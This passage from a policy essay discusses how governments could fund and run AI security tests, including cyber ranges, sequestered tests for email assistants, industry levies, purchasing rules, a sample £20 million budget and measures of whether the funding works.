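IFP says that evaluations can run "for many years" before they need major updates, so the centre can later move staff to other work. That seems too optimistic for tests of the most capable models, because two models solved Zero Energy when AISI first used it. Governments that budget for long-lived tests will probably set aside too little to replace them.

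A funder can compare tests by their cost per useful month. A £500,000 range costs about £33,000 a month if it stays useful for 15 months, and £125,000 a month if it stays useful for only four. If £125,000 a month is too much, the funder could build a simpler test faster, or reuse the old network with new weaknesses. A range that the leading models have solved can still be useful for testing downloadable models.

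Rapid change is a stronger argument against a single large purchase than against public funding in general. Governments could pay for each new range in stages and cancel it if models pass an early version.

### Is government too slow?

In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argues that the US government struggles to compete with industry for AI experts because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments. He also calls its procurement processes "dysfunctional". More money will not solve these problems if a funding agency can't hire anyone to spend it well.

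A government could hold one competition in advance to approve, say, eight suppliers, then order a new set of attacks from any of them within weeks. It should reopen the list every year so that new companies can join. US agencies can use "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the usual contracting rules. Kraprayoon proposes recruiting researchers for fixed terms to award small grants quickly.

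Kraprayoon cites a finding that more than 10 per cent of projects under an earlier American fast-grant scheme led to "transformative" results. That is encouraging for research, where one success can make up for many failures, but it does not justify choosing the operator of a cyber range quickly.

### Making companies pay

Companies that profit from AI could pay for security testing through a levy, which would stop any of them from free-riding on the others. If the companies covered had combined AI revenue of £50 billion, a levy of 0.02 per cent would raise £10 million a year. But foreign developers of free models might pay nothing, and the companies that paid most would probably demand a say in the tests.

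ARI wants mandatory testing to be the first step in any national framework. Developers would pay for each test, but someone would still have to build a good one. If 20 developers each spent £1 million building their own, the total would be £20 million and nobody could compare the results. A government could instead build one sequestered test and charge developers for each run, with lower fees for small companies. The law should require a current, approved test without naming a particular benchmark, or companies may still be using that benchmark years after it has saturated.

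*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), doubts that rigid rules can keep up with AI. It recommends clearer liability, support for insurance, more transparency and the use of government purchasing. Liability works best when victims can trace their losses. In the caterer example, the company might not discover for months that its calendar had leaked. It might then have to work out whether to blame the assistant's developer, the employee who installed it or the email provider.

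Gekker and colleagues suggest giving some legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to companies that follow verified good practice. This would give companies a reason to take a shared test, but also a stronger reason to train for it. The safe harbour should therefore depend on a sequestered test and expire when the test does.

Purchasing rules are probably the easiest place to start. A health service could refuse to buy any email assistant without a recent score from an independent test. Suppliers would have to fix weaknesses to win the contract, which would also benefit other customers who use the same product. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) already proposed a federal testbed for AI that agencies use to serve the public.

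Purchasing rules would do less for products that governments don't buy. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand more security than consumers, who often know little about the risks and don't bear all of the costs. It also notes that outsiders can't easily see how a developer uses its own models internally. Purchasing rules would not reach that use, so governments may need disclosure rules as well.

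These measures could pay for running tests, and a levy could also pay for building them. None would automatically produce a public collection of ordinary emails or maintain a free tool. Governments would still have to choose projects and find someone to maintain them.

### A sample portfolio

A medium-sized country with £20 million a year for five years could divide the money like this. All the sums are invented.

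| Purpose | Yearly sum | How to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails from 20 organisations, and records of real attacks | £4 million | Five-year contract |
| A shared cyber range with live supervision and two new networks a year | £6 million | Staged contract |
| A sequestered test for email assistants and other agents | £4 million | Permanent institution |
| Repairs to open tools and benchmarks | £1.5 million | Renewable contracts |
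| New attacks | £1.5 million | Prizes and fast grants |
| Computing credits | £1 million | Small grants |
| Outside checks of isolation, labels and scores | £1 million | Contracts with separate suppliers |
| Reserve for urgent work | £1 million | Orders from approved suppliers |

The first £4 million could pay each of the 20 organisations £100,000 to remove private details from 30,000 emails and supply them, enough for a thorough false-alarm test. That would leave half the money for labelling, legal work and incident records. The £1.5 million for repairs would employ 15 maintainers at £100,000 each.

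The range takes the largest share because it needs trained people watching whenever a dangerous test is running. A country with only £2 million a year should not build one, because a cheap range without proper supervision would be worse than none. It could instead spend £1 million on ordinary emails in its own languages, £500,000 on repairs, and the other £500,000 on time on another country's range.

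The government should adjust the shares of funding as it learns what people use. If researchers leave half their computing credits unspent because developers won't give them access to models, the government should move the money and negotiate for access instead. If private companies start to sell good collections of ordinary emails, the government could stop collecting its own and buy licences for charities and universities.

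### How to tell whether it is working

The funder should count how many outside organisations ran a test in the past year and how many came back after their first attempt. These are better measures than downloads, which are easy to count but also easy to inflate. The funder should also count small companies and foreign users separately, because a range with 40 users is not widely shared if 35 of them belong to the same government.

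Tracking fixes would be a more direct way to measure whether funded tests improve security. When a test reveals a weakness, the operator could record whether the developer fixed it and how long that took, then retry the attack with several variations. Simply counting fixes would reward the discovery of trivial flaws, so outside experts should grade a sample of the flaws by seriousness.

How long a funder takes to replace a saturated test is a good measure of its performance. If the leading models solve a range in January and its replacement opens in November, governments go ten months without a useful warning. The funder could also publish how quickly it repairs reported faults, how often its containment fails and how many of its labels are wrong.

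None of these measures shows what would have happened without the money. Computing credits offer a cheap way to find out. If 100 qualified groups apply and the funder can support only 50, it can choose them by lottery and compare winners with losers a year later. If the winners found and reported 30 serious weaknesses and the losers 25, the credits probably made little difference, and the gap could easily be chance. The economists who studied TREC had no such comparison, so they had to ask people to guess what would have happened without it.

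FAS recommends authorising its enlarged centre for five years, with an independent review after three. A similar timetable would suit this portfolio, provided the government decides beforehand what would count as failure. For example, it could agree to close the range if fewer than 15 outside organisations had used it by the third year. Without such a rule, the reviewers will mostly hear from people who run or use the range, who will want it to continue.
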